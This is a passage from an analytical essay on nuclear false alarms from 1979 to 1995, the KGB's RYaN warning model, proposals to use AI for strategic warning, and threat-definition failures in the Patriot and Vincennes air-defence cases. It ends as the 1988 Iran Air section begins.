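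NORAD had scheduled a test of new warning software on an offline backup system, using what the U.S. Space Force calls a World War III simulation. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, the simulated data crossed "inexplicably" into the live display. Hartinger (1980), the general who commanded NORAD, wrote that four months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault. He did not know whether human error, computer error or both had caused it. The Union of Concerned Scientists repeats a simpler, popular version, in which a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer.

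Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of money. Afterwards it got a separate test site that cost $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

Accounts also differ on how strongly the military reacted. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a President could direct a nuclear war, though without the President aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that bomber crews boarded their planes and missile crews went on the highest alert. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told President Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. Brown was writing within two weeks of the event, with access to the records, but he also wanted to reassure the President. In 1985, GAO testified that the false warnings of the period had brought American forces "uncomfortably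 close to premature reactions".

Brown's memorandum is the best evidence of how the alarm ended. It survives in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom 1979) with a covering note from William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Brown wrote that within a minute officials at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed things that could not be true of a real mass attack. The warning satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines. In less than six minutes a threat assessment conference concluded that the attack was spurious.

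The officials could see this because they had more than one source of information. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars sent their data straight to all four major command posts. NORAD, one of the four, also analysed the data and sent its own version to the other three. On 9 November NORAD's version disagreed with the data sent directly.

Herbert Lin uses this alarm in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* to show how AI could increase nuclear risk. He argues that an AI that combined all the early-warning sensor data to decide whether an attack was under way "would almost certainly" have judged this alarm to be real. A realistic training tape, by definition, supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Only someone who could check information beyond the sensor data would realise that the warning was false.

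Brown's account contradicts that premise. The simulated attack appeared on the displays but not in the sensor data, and officials rejected it after checking that data. An AI connected directly to the satellites and radars would have detected no attack, while one that read only NORAD's processed output would have taken the attack as real, as Lin says, because the simulation had entered before that point. Lin's conclusion therefore depends on where engineers connect the AI, which he does not address.

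A rough calculation shows how much the direct feeds mattered. Suppose that, based on the display alone, the probability of a real attack was 50%. Suppose also that working satellites and radars would miss a 200-missile attack only once in 10,000 times, and that they always show nothing when a simulation leaks into the display. If they show nothing, the probability of an attack falls to about 0.01%.

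A trained classifier given both the display and the sensor data might not reason like this. In a simulated attack all the channels agree, because the same program produces them. In recordings of harmless events, the display hardly ever shows hundreds of missiles. The classifier would never have been trained on a display full of missiles alongside silent sensors, so nobody could predict which it would follow. An engineer could fix this with a rule that the sensors must support any mass attack shown on the display, but only after thinking of the case.

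Lin's argument is stronger if simulated data enter the warning system closer to the sensors. If an exercise fed artificial signals into the satellite ground stations and radar sites, the sensor data would match the display, and staff would have to know about the exercise or telephone to ask. A false alarm could also be more dangerous if it coincided with a real launch. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and one of them seemed at first to threaten the United States. If the simulation had leaked on that day, the satellites would have detected real launches. Sagan thinks the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

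A classifier trained on synthetic attacks would be more vulnerable to a leaked simulation than the officers were, because engineers would probably produce its training data with tools like those that warning centres use for software tests. The leaked data would then resemble the classifier's examples of an attack more closely than a real attack could, even in its artificial noise.

Seven months later, expectations about how an attack would unfold helped staff to reject an alarm. On 3 June 1980 a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles on their way, and more 18 seconds later. The display then cleared, and later showed land-based missiles. A faulty circuit in NORAD's communications equipment was randomly inserting the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Air Force staff gave Hart and Goldwater's investigators three reasons for disbelieving the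 data: the sensors had detected nothing, different command posts were receiving different numbers, and the reports did not follow any sequence that a missile attack would produce.

The last reason depends on knowing what sequence to expect. The senators weren't entirely reassured, and asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that began amid stray data, and whether anyone could write checklists "to cover every possible scenario".

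A famous story about the 1979 alarm may belong to the June 1980 one. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and eventually reported 2,200 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection places the call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, because the first false reports that night came at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time, and stray 2s could produce the number 2,200.

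### Five missiles from Montana, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the centre south of Moscow that checked these warnings, and he had only minutes to do it.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, proposed a likely cause. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the long path through the atmosphere would absorb reflected sunlight. High clouds over Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have been above most of the absorbing air. Near the autumn equinox, the Sun, the base and the satellite lined up, and the clouds reflected sunlight like mirrors instead of scattering it. As different clouds caught the light, the system counted new launches. Forden and colleagues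 call this a guess, but it fits with the Soviet Union apparently starting to watch the same fields from a second angle the following year, using a satellite over the Atlantic.

Soviet leaders feared an American first strike, and their intelligence services were collecting signs of one in an operation called RYaN. Petrov believed that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. He later called this his main reason for judging the alarm false, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016).

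Petrov had other reasons to doubt the warning, which Chatham House, the London policy institute, pieced together mostly from interviews he gave years later. All five missiles seemed to come from one base. The Soviet Union had rushed the new satellite system into service, and 12 of its satellites had already failed. Petrov, an engineer by training, had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. The computer gave the warning its highest grade of reliability, which made him more suspicious because he did not think the system could justify that grade in those conditions. He had no confirmation from radar or telescopes. He put the odds that the warning was real at 50/50 and reported a false alarm.

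It is hard to know how much each reason mattered. The Soviet Union kept the incident secret until the 1990s, and most of the evidence is Petrov's own recollection. He may also have been less alone in the decision than the usual story suggests. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone automatically to the General Staff, because Petrov remembered people there calling him for more information.

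The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence at first, because Soviet radars could not have detected real missiles from Montana until several minutes later. Until then, Petrov had to rely on his doubts about the equipment and his beliefs about the Americans.

Soviet engineers training software to do the same job in 1983 would have needed a launch detector and an attack classifier. The launch detector would probably have repeated the satellite system's mistake, unless its training data included sunlight on high cloud at the equinox. Designers had missed such things before. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes off the Moon. The attack classifier, trained on massive American strikes, would probably have classified five launches from one base as "no attack". Petrov reached the same conclusion, but he also knew about the computer's faults.

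The same belief would have led a Soviet officer to dismiss a real demonstration shot. If the United States had fired one missile from Montana during a crisis, to explode over the Arctic as a warning, he would have seen a single launch from one base, too few for a massive attack, and nothing on radar in the first minutes. The American dispute in 1981 over whether NATO had plans for such a shot was public, so he could have read in the newspapers that a war might not begin with a massive attack. NATO would more likely have used a shorter-range weapon, but an officer who assumed that a handful of missiles can't be an attack would have dismissed that too.

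In October 1979, American staff faced a false alarm that looked much like a demonstration shot. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that a West Coast radar had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land in the sea 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had actually picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Although the report showed only one missile, the duty officers held a threat assessment conference and considered a higher-level call that would have included Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense.

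Petrov's conclusion can be defended without his assumption about the Americans. Five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet Union's nuclear forces, so its leaders would have lost little by waiting for the radars, even if the missiles were real. This argument relies on what Soviet planners knew about their own forces, so it doesn't require guessing American intentions. Its weakness is that five missiles aimed at Moscow could have killed the people who would order a reply. Still, it supports telling a leader to wait, while the belief that nobody starts a war with five missiles supports telling a leader that there is no attack. A classifier that can report only "massive attack" or "no attack" cannot convey the advice to wait.

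### A research rocket from Norway, 1995

The 1995 alarm came after the Cold War had ended. On 25 January, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Operators at the Olenegorsk radar station in Arctic Russia saw a track that resembled that of a Trident II, the missile carried by American submarines. The rocket was much larger than earlier Norwegian ones, and its first stage came from a retired American tactical missile.

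Chatham House reports that the Russians considered the possibility that a surprise attack would begin with a single missile, whose nuclear explosion would create an electromagnetic pulse to blind Russian radars before the main strike. They also considered a possible attack on the Kola Peninsula, where Russia keeps nuclear submarines. In 1993 an American submarine had collided with a Russian missile submarine in the Arctic Ocean, which may have made the operators quicker to see a threat.

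On 21 December Norway's foreign ministry had sent letters to neighbouring countries, including Russia, with the launch site, a range of possible dates and the areas where parts of the rocket would fall. The radar operators did not have this information. Some accounts blame the Russian foreign ministry for failing to pass it on, while an American senator claimed that the letter got lost in the mail.

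There is little evidence of how the alarm ended, except that Russia did not retaliate. Russia's satellites were working properly and watching the American missile fields. Presumably they reported no launches there, which would have been evidence against a large attack.

Accounts disagree more about how dangerous the incident was. In the best-known version, President Boris Yeltsin heard of the launch within minutes and activated the Cheget, the briefcase through which a Russian leader can authorise a nuclear strike. That would have been the first time a Russian or Soviet leader had done so in response to an alert. Sceptics say officials staged the activation the next day so that Yeltsin could display the readiness of his forces. Chatham House concludes that the timing of his involvement is unclear because few official documents are available.

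Even a genuine activation of the Cheget would have left further steps before a launch. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces, described the Cheget as a means of giving permission, after which military crews would still have to act. According to one analysis of the Russian system, radars must also verify a missile attack signal before the President and his advisers decide on retaliation. Relations were also good, and in 1994 Russia had agreed separately with the United States, Britain and China not to aim nuclear missiles at one another. The sceptical version is at least as plausible as the dramatic one, but in both, trained operators mistook a research rocket for a possible attack.

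The track would have differed from a classifier's recordings of harmless Norwegian launches, which would have come from smaller rockets. If the classifier's library included an opening attack with one high-altitude burst, an apparent lone Trident off northern Norway would have matched that scenario almost perfectly, and the classifier would probably have reported an attack. A classifier trained only on massive strikes would probably have reported nothing, and Petrov's rule would have led to the same result. Neither classifier would have taken account of the letter or the state of relations with Washington unless somebody had supplied that information.

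### The same alarms under two scenario libraries

The table gives the probable output of two hypothetical classifiers for each alarm, one trained only on massive attacks and the other on small attacks as well. All the entries are inferences. The 1979 alarm has two rows because the output depends on where the classifier gets its data.

| Alarm | Trained on massive attacks only | Trained on small attacks too |
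|---|---|---|
| 1962, one missile from Cuba | No attack | Limited attack |
| 1979, reading NORAD's display | Massive attack | Massive attack |
| 1979, reading the sensors directly | No attack | No attack |
| 1983, five missiles from one base | No attack | Uncertain; depends on the scenario weights |
| 1995, one missile off Norway | No attack | High-altitude burst |

The classifier with narrower training makes one mistake, and the other makes three or four. This is a poor reason to prefer the narrow one, because every alarm in the table was false, and a program that always reported "no attack" would have a perfect score. The narrow classifier does well on these cases because it reports "no attack" whenever the apparent attack is small, even if the attack is real.

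Adding more kinds of attack to the library would also make some false alarms more believable. The scenario of a single high-altitude burst covers a danger that Petrov's belief leaves out, but Russian officers had reason to fear a research rocket in 1995 because of that same scenario. Describing small attacks more accurately wouldn't solve this problem, because a research rocket, a falling rocket body and a demonstration shot can produce much the same track.

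The expected scenario helped the people on duty in 1983, when Petrov's belief that a real attack would be massive led him to judge correctly that the alarm was false. It misled them in the other three cases, at least at first. The expected missile from Cuba in 1962, the expected mass strike in 1979 and the feared high-altitude burst in 1995 each made something harmless look like the start of a war. The 1962 and 1979 alarms were recognized as false because a test was running and, in 1979, because the sensors detected no missiles. No library of attack scenarios, however broad, would have included that information, because it had nothing to do with enemy plans. In 1995 the equivalent information was in a letter that Norway had sent five weeks earlier.

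## Computer models of how a war would begin, from RYaN to current proposals

Stanislav Petrov had minutes to judge a warning about missiles that seemed to be already in flight, but Soviet intelligence wanted to learn of an attack days before launch. From 1981 its officers abroad searched for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, in a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In Moscow the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, also ran a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength. American documents call the model VRYAN, where the V stands for "surprise", but some writers use RYaN and VRYAN interchangeably.

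As far as is publicly known, nobody trained the RYaN model on examples. Its designers still had to decide what would lead to a nuclear attack, as anyone building an attack classifier must today.

### A score for Soviet strength

The main source on the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The government released it in 2015 with many passages blacked out. According to the review, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979. KGB officials had told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that they could not assess the balance of power without such a model.

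The model's database held 40,000 weighted elements. The Board never saw the list but reported that the elements came from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

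The model combined all this into a single score for the Soviet Union, with American power fixed at 100. Soviet experts thought the country would be safe from an American first strike at 60, and preferred 70. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to one sentence whose source the censors removed, a Soviet preemptive attack would follow within a few weeks. By 1984 the score was 45.

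The formula is not public, but the result of any weighted score depends heavily on the weights. Suppose the model had only two elements, and on the same scale the Soviet Union scored 80 for military power and 30 for its economy (invented numbers):

score = military weight × 80 + economic weight × 30

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 65 and the country is safe. Reversing the weights lowers the score to 45, five points from the critical threshold, although nothing about either superpower has changed.

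The model's score measured strength, but the KGB wanted to know about American intentions. Its analysts connected the two by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. None of the model's 40,000 elements could have shown that this assumption was wrong. Under it, a bad year for the Soviet economy could make an American attack look closer even if Washington had done nothing. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949 and kept a large lead for years afterwards without attacking, which was some evidence against the assumption. A KGB analyst could reasonably have replied that the early American arsenal was small and that the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in return.

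### The lesson of 1941

In *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study published by the CIA's history centre, Fischer (1997) traces much of this thinking to the German invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941. Soviet spies had given Stalin detailed and timely warnings, but he rejected them because he believed that Hitler would not fight on two fronts or attack without first issuing an ultimatum. Fischer argues that Stalin's successors may have decided it was safer to assume the worst, so they designed RYaN to look for evidence of a surprise attack.

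This was a change from the 1970s. According to the Board, Soviet doctrine then was generally that a nuclear war would develop in stages, from a political crisis to a conventional war, then nuclear war in Europe, and only then an exchange between the superpowers. The Soviet Union organised its warning systems and forces around that expectation, and they needed several days to reach full readiness.

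New American weapons helped change Soviet expectations of how a war would begin. Soviet planners calculated that Pershing II missiles, which the United States began deploying in West Germany in late 1983, would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. Warsaw Pact sources gave the missile a range of 2,500 kilometres, but its real range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites. Better information about the missile could have corrected that error, but Soviet leaders could not have settled by measurement whether Ronald Reagan's America resembled Hitler's Germany.

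The experience of 1941 also shaped what officers looked for. Stalin distrusted secret sources, which an enemy could corrupt, and preferred indirect signs that would be hard to hide. Fischer recounts that Soviet military intelligence surveyed mutton prices in occupied Europe, reasoning that the German army would need sheepskin coats for a winter campaign in Russia and that slaughtering the sheep would make meat cheaper. But Hitler expected to win by autumn and did not prepare for winter, so the price drop never came before Germany invaded. The story comes from Viktor Suvorov, a Soviet defector whose other claims about 1941 many historians reject. If true, it is an early example of a missed attack caused by a mistaken idea of how the enemy would prepare.

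### Officers who were told what to look for

Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, announced the collection programme at a closed conference in May 1981. Moscow's instructions to its officers abroad became more detailed over the next two years. It told those in the United States to watch the aircraft from which the President could direct a war, and the movement of money, gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings. It told those in London to observe banks, post offices and slaughterhouses, and to report changes in blood donation. Fischer notes that Moscow expected the price paid for blood to rise before a war, although British donors are not paid.

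The KGB's list of indicators grew to 292, in five categories. The catalogue is among the translated files of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, that Schaefer, Jones and Fischer introduce in *Forecasting Nuclear War*. Some indicators concern the White House car park, and the Stasi thought it could monitor 226 of the 292 to some degree. If each of those 226 had a 5% chance of appearing in any peaceful fortnight, a modest rate chosen for illustration, Moscow would receive on average about 11 signs of war every two weeks by chance.

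The way officers reported made this worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, said that officers had to send alarming information even when they did not believe it. According to the Board, none of the London officers who reported on politics thought an American attack was close, but they forwarded whatever fitted the list. One reported a local campaign for blood donors, and Moscow praised the report as especially interesting. In March 1984 the London station sent a British newspaper's story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". That month a junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC.

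Officers usually did not name their sources, so analysts in Moscow could not easily tell whether a report came from a newspaper or a secret source, or whether several reports repeated the same story. Counting one story several times can make an attack seem much more likely than the evidence warrants. Suppose the odds of an attack are 1 to 99, and one report doubles them. The probability rises from 1% to about 2%. If ten stations send the same newspaper story and an analyst treats the reports as independent, the odds double ten times and the probability reaches 91%. The KGB probably did no such calculation, but anyone who grows more worried with each repeat of a story makes roughly the same mistake.

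The Board called the process "a self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which worried them further. At least some trivial items also entered the database, though the evidence does not show whether they affected the score of 45.

A warning service has to tell its officers what to look for, and much of RYaN's list was sensible. Nate Jones, a nuclear historian who wrote part of the introduction to the East German files, thinks the full list makes RYaN look more rational than earlier accounts did. Its compilers had identified the presidential command aircraft, and they asked officers to watch large military exercises, which could hide real preparations. From February 1983, Moscow required a report every two weeks even when there was nothing to report. The empty reports could have shown how rarely the signs appeared in peacetime, but the London station often failed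 to send them, and Moscow had to issue reminders.

### How frightened Soviet leaders were

In May and August 1984, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent and that their warnings were propaganda. The Board rejected that conclusion six years later, citing secret Soviet speeches and directives, Gordievsky's information, and unusual military activity around Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that practised the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet forces had moved nuclear weapons to their delivery units by helicopter, suspended nearly all flights except reconnaissance for a week, and placed some aircraft on 30-minute readiness.

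Some scholars doubted that the Soviet fear was real or that the exercise was as dangerous as others claimed. Fischer reports that Jeremy Azrael, a RAND analyst, argued in 1986 that the war scare was a coordinated script intended to stop new American missiles from being deployed in West Germany. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, later questioned senior Soviet political and military officials and found none who had heard of Able Archer. They also denied that it had come to the Politburo's attention.

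Fischer concludes that the Soviet fear was genuine but that Able Archer probably alarmed the White House more than the Kremlin. The evidence best supports this middle position. The KGB would hardly have spent ten years on a secret programme to collect signs of an attack merely to impress Western voters, and the Politburo could have been afraid without following any particular exercise. But the Soviet alert was limited to selected units, and even the Board found its seriousness "difficult to gauge". The East German files add little about November 1983 because the Stasi did not begin systematic collection for RYaN until early 1985.

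There is less evidence for the computer model than for the collection programme. Gordievsky recorded hearing of a large model that assigned weights to military, economic and psychological factors, but he placed it in the Defence Ministry, not the KGB. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, remarked in 1984 that Soviet computer plans were in danger of never being carried out. The figures of 40,000 elements and a score of 45 come from the Board, whose sources remain secret.

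The Board also could not establish how much the model influenced the Politburo. It found no military plans tied to the score, but thought that leaders trained as engineers might have trusted a number that looked scientific. If they did, the main danger was that a falling score would make a preemptive strike seem prudent, rather than that the computer would launch one itself.

American analysts knew that the United States was not planning an attack, and the Board thought they had assumed too readily that Soviet leaders knew it too. It recommended that analysts write out several explanations and rate separately how likely each one was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought that the Soviet fear of attack was more likely to be propaganda than real. But if it was real, treating it as propaganda could have led American commanders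 to hold exercises that made war more likely. Separate ratings would also have helped the designers of the Soviet score.

### Simulating conflict thousands of times

Machine learning has revived the ambition to calculate how a war would start. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) proposes that American and British intelligence agencies build a simulation of the ways conflict might erupt. The report is a joint project of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. It covers many kinds of political crisis, but its examples of the warnings governments need include Chinese troop movements in the Taiwan Strait and a North Korean nuclear launch towards Seoul.

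The plan has three phases. First, the agencies would agree on common standards for recording past events and try to quantify things such as leaders' intentions, grievances and biases. Next, they would use separate models to assist analysts while testing a prototype of a more general one. Finally, they would build a single simulation of the factors that cause or prevent conflict, fill gaps in the data with synthetic data, and run the simulation thousands of times.

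Balakrishnan and colleagues found no AI system today that can reliably predict geopolitical crises. Crises are rare, the records are inconsistent, and leaders may act impulsively or opportunistically in ways that even secret intelligence does not reveal. They still expect better AI to help within a few years, especially by tracking indicators of conflict more accurately, which is what the KGB wanted from its list of 292 indicators.

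The new plan improves on VRYAN most clearly in how it sets the weights. Soviet specialists chose theirs based on their understanding of the last world war, whereas the new plan would have engineers continually retrain and re-weight the models as data arrived. This should work best where data is plentiful, as with riots, border clashes and insurgent attacks. For the first hours of a nuclear war, the weights would still come from whoever wrote the simulation. Someone would also have to choose a number to represent a foreign leader's grievance, which seems no easier than rating the Soviet economy against the American one.

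Running a simulation thousands of times does not solve this. Suppose a simulated leader attacks whenever the expected losses fall below some limit, and this happens in 2% of 10,000 runs. With that many runs, chance alone would rarely move the result by more than about 0.3 percentage points. But another modeller who thinks the leader would accept slightly higher losses might get 8%, which would look just as precise. More runs cannot show which modeller understands the leader, though they can reveal routes to war that follow from the assumptions and that nobody had noticed.

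The new models would also be easier to prove wrong than VRYAN was, at least in part. Researchers have already held a competition to test models of conflict in Africa, and Balakrishnan and colleagues cite an American military system called Raven Sentry that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. If a model gives a 30% chance of an attack on each of 100 occasions, analysts can check whether about 30 attacks happen. Nobody can do this for nuclear war, but a good record on insurgents might persuade officials to trust the same system's nuclear forecasts, even though those would rest on quite different evidence.

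Waiting for an attack that never comes is also a weak test, because a believer could conclude that Soviet vigilance had prevented it. The Board thought Moscow's urgency faded in late 1984 probably in part because the expected American attack had not occurred, but the opposite reaction would have been just as easy to justify. KGB officers were still compiling monthly reports in April 1989, and according to Fischer, Moscow did not cancel RYaN until November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved.

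The new proposals still carry a risk of feedback, though it could take a different form. The 2025 plan sensibly treats the models' outputs as data for analysts to compare with other evidence. But the KGB officers in London could also use their own judgement, and they sent the reports anyway because headquarters wanted them. Feedback could also occur within a simulation if engineers used one version to generate synthetic conflicts and trained the next version on them, because the first version's assumptions would then look like evidence. Labelling the synthetic records would help, just as named sources would have helped the analysts in Moscow.

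Speed would make such a loop harder to interrupt. RYaN ran on fortnightly reports, which gave officers in London and Moscow time to notice, by the middle of 1984, that the instructions were becoming a ritual. The Defense Innovation Unit's call for threat-tracking software does not mention nuclear warning, but it specifies results within five seconds. If such a system also directed sensors towards whatever it already suspected, it could repeat the KGB's loop many times before anyone had read the first report.

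## Threat definitions that failed in conventional air defence

The KGB watched for an American attack that never came, so nobody could check its list of indicators against a real one. Air defence crews do meet real enemies, so after a failure investigators can compare the description of the threat built into the crews' equipment and training with what was actually in the sky. Official inquiries did this for two failures of the American Patriot missile system, in 1991 and 2003, and for an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. None of the three cases involved machine learning, but they are useful because the inquiries were detailed enough to separate a wrong description of the enemy from wrong expectations about how crews would use the equipment, and from mistakes by the people on duty.

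### A clock left running, Dhahran 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery assigned to protect the air base there never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

Engineers originally designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying over Europe at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. They expected a battery to operate at one site for a few hours, then move to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, batteries generally stayed in fixed positions and defended against Scuds, which fly at about 3,750 miles per hour.

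When Patriot's radar detects an object that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where a Scud would be at the next look:

next position = last position + velocity × time elapsed

The computer then processes only the radar echoes from a small area around that position, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and the battery can fire. If the gate is in the wrong place, the radar can be pointing at a real Scud while the computer does not process its echoes.

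The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the program had to convert the count into seconds, which means multiplying by 0.1. Computers store numbers in binary, where 0.1 has an endless string of digits, much as 1/3 does in decimal. Patriot's computer had room for only 24 bits, so it cut the string short. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds on every tenth counted:

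time error = 0.000000095 seconds × number of tenths counted

After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, and the error had grown to about a third of a second. If two clock readings had the same error, it would cancel when the program subtracted one from the other. GAO doesn't explain why this didn't happen, but presumably the program didn't convert every reading in the same way.

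| Hours of continuous running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by half or more, which happens after about 20 hours of continuous running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset its clock to zero.

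The faster target made the problem worse but did not cause it. A given time error shifts the gate in proportion to the target's speed, and GAO's distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second, three times as fast as the aircraft Patriot was meant for. If the gate was the same size for both, a battery could have tracked those aircraft for about 60 hours instead of 20, but it would still have failed well before 100. The main fault was therefore in the assumptions about how the system would be used.

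The Army had a chance to correct the error. American commanders refused to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, but Israeli commanders used them. On 11 February the Patriot office in Alabama received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the radar's range gate after eight hours of running. Officials could have calculated from this that the limit was about 20 hours, but they didn't. They assumed that other crews weren't running their systems for eight hours at a time. They wrote corrected software, and on 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without specifying a number of hours.

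The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), it had arrived in Saudi Arabia on the 24th. Both dates can be correct, since GAO blames the delay on wartime transport.

A perfect description of the Scud would not have saved the soldiers at Dhahran, because the Patriot's fault depended on how long its computer had been running. The Army ran an endurance test only after the war. Someone simulating attacks to train a warning model could miss a similar fault. They would vary the enemy's missiles, the weather and the launch times, but would have little reason to vary how long the warning computer had been switched on. If every simulated attack began just after the computer was started, the fault would never appear.

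### A Tornado classed as a missile, Kuwait 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The battery's operators therefore thought they were under attack, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

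The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they allowed for the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board concluded that the criteria should have been "much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq".

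The board listed these criteria among eight contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF equipment was not replying, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could learn what else was flying only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The crew had also trained mainly on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms. Their training and the computer's criteria therefore relied on the same general picture of the enemy, which made the crew a weak check on the computer.

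Other official accounts assign blame slightly differently. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the findings to Parliament, cited the "wide classification criteria" but said that no single cause was to blame. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment and found no negligence by the crew, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). These accounts are compatible, because the British board also believed that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the shooting.

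The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. The full report is classified, and the public summary does not discuss how broad the criteria were. In the summary, the Board criticises something close to scenario weights. Patriot operated largely automatically, and its crews learned to trust the software. That would make sense under heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. It engaged all nine missiles, and the Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so.

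Those numbers affect how likely a silent aircraft is to be hostile. If 1% of friendly flights had faulty IFF equipment, there would be about 410 silent friendly flights in the campaign. The 1% rate is invented, though the Board says that the system "performed very poorly". The Board mentions no real anti-radiation missile fired at a Patriot battery. Under those conditions, nearly every silent object that met the broad criteria would be friendly, even if the criteria accurately described the world's anti-radiation missiles.

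Narrower criteria also carry a risk. If Iraq had secretly bought a foreign missile that didn't fit them, the computer might have failed to recognise it, and the battery's crew could have died. The board's advice depends on accurate intelligence about Iraq's weapons, and commanders in the same war were preparing for chemical warheads that Iraq turned out not to have. Still, the advice seems right for this case. The battery had no assigned role against aircraft, and many friendly aircraft were flying overhead, so it needed strong evidence before firing on one.

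Less than two weeks later, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. Theodore Postol, one of the physicists who explained the Soviet false alarm of 1983, has suggested another cause for the two shootdowns. According to MIT Technology Review, he thinks batteries placed close together may have picked up one another's radar signals and created false targets, which the computers then matched to real aircraft. This is conjecture, and the British board explained the Tornado shootdown without it. If it is right about the F-18, the fault lay in the Army's assumptions about how Patriot would be used, which did not include so many batteries operating side by side.

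The Tornado is the clearest of the three cases of a faulty threat definition, although a working IFF reply or better communications might have prevented the deaths anyway. The Patriot crew deserve the least blame. *Not by Widgets Alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that an Army Research Laboratory team concluded the crews in the 2003 shootdowns had done what they were trained to do. The team traced their apparent errors to decisions that designers, software engineers, testers and trainers had made years earlier.

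### An airliner taken for a fighter, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The crew of the Vincennes believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them.

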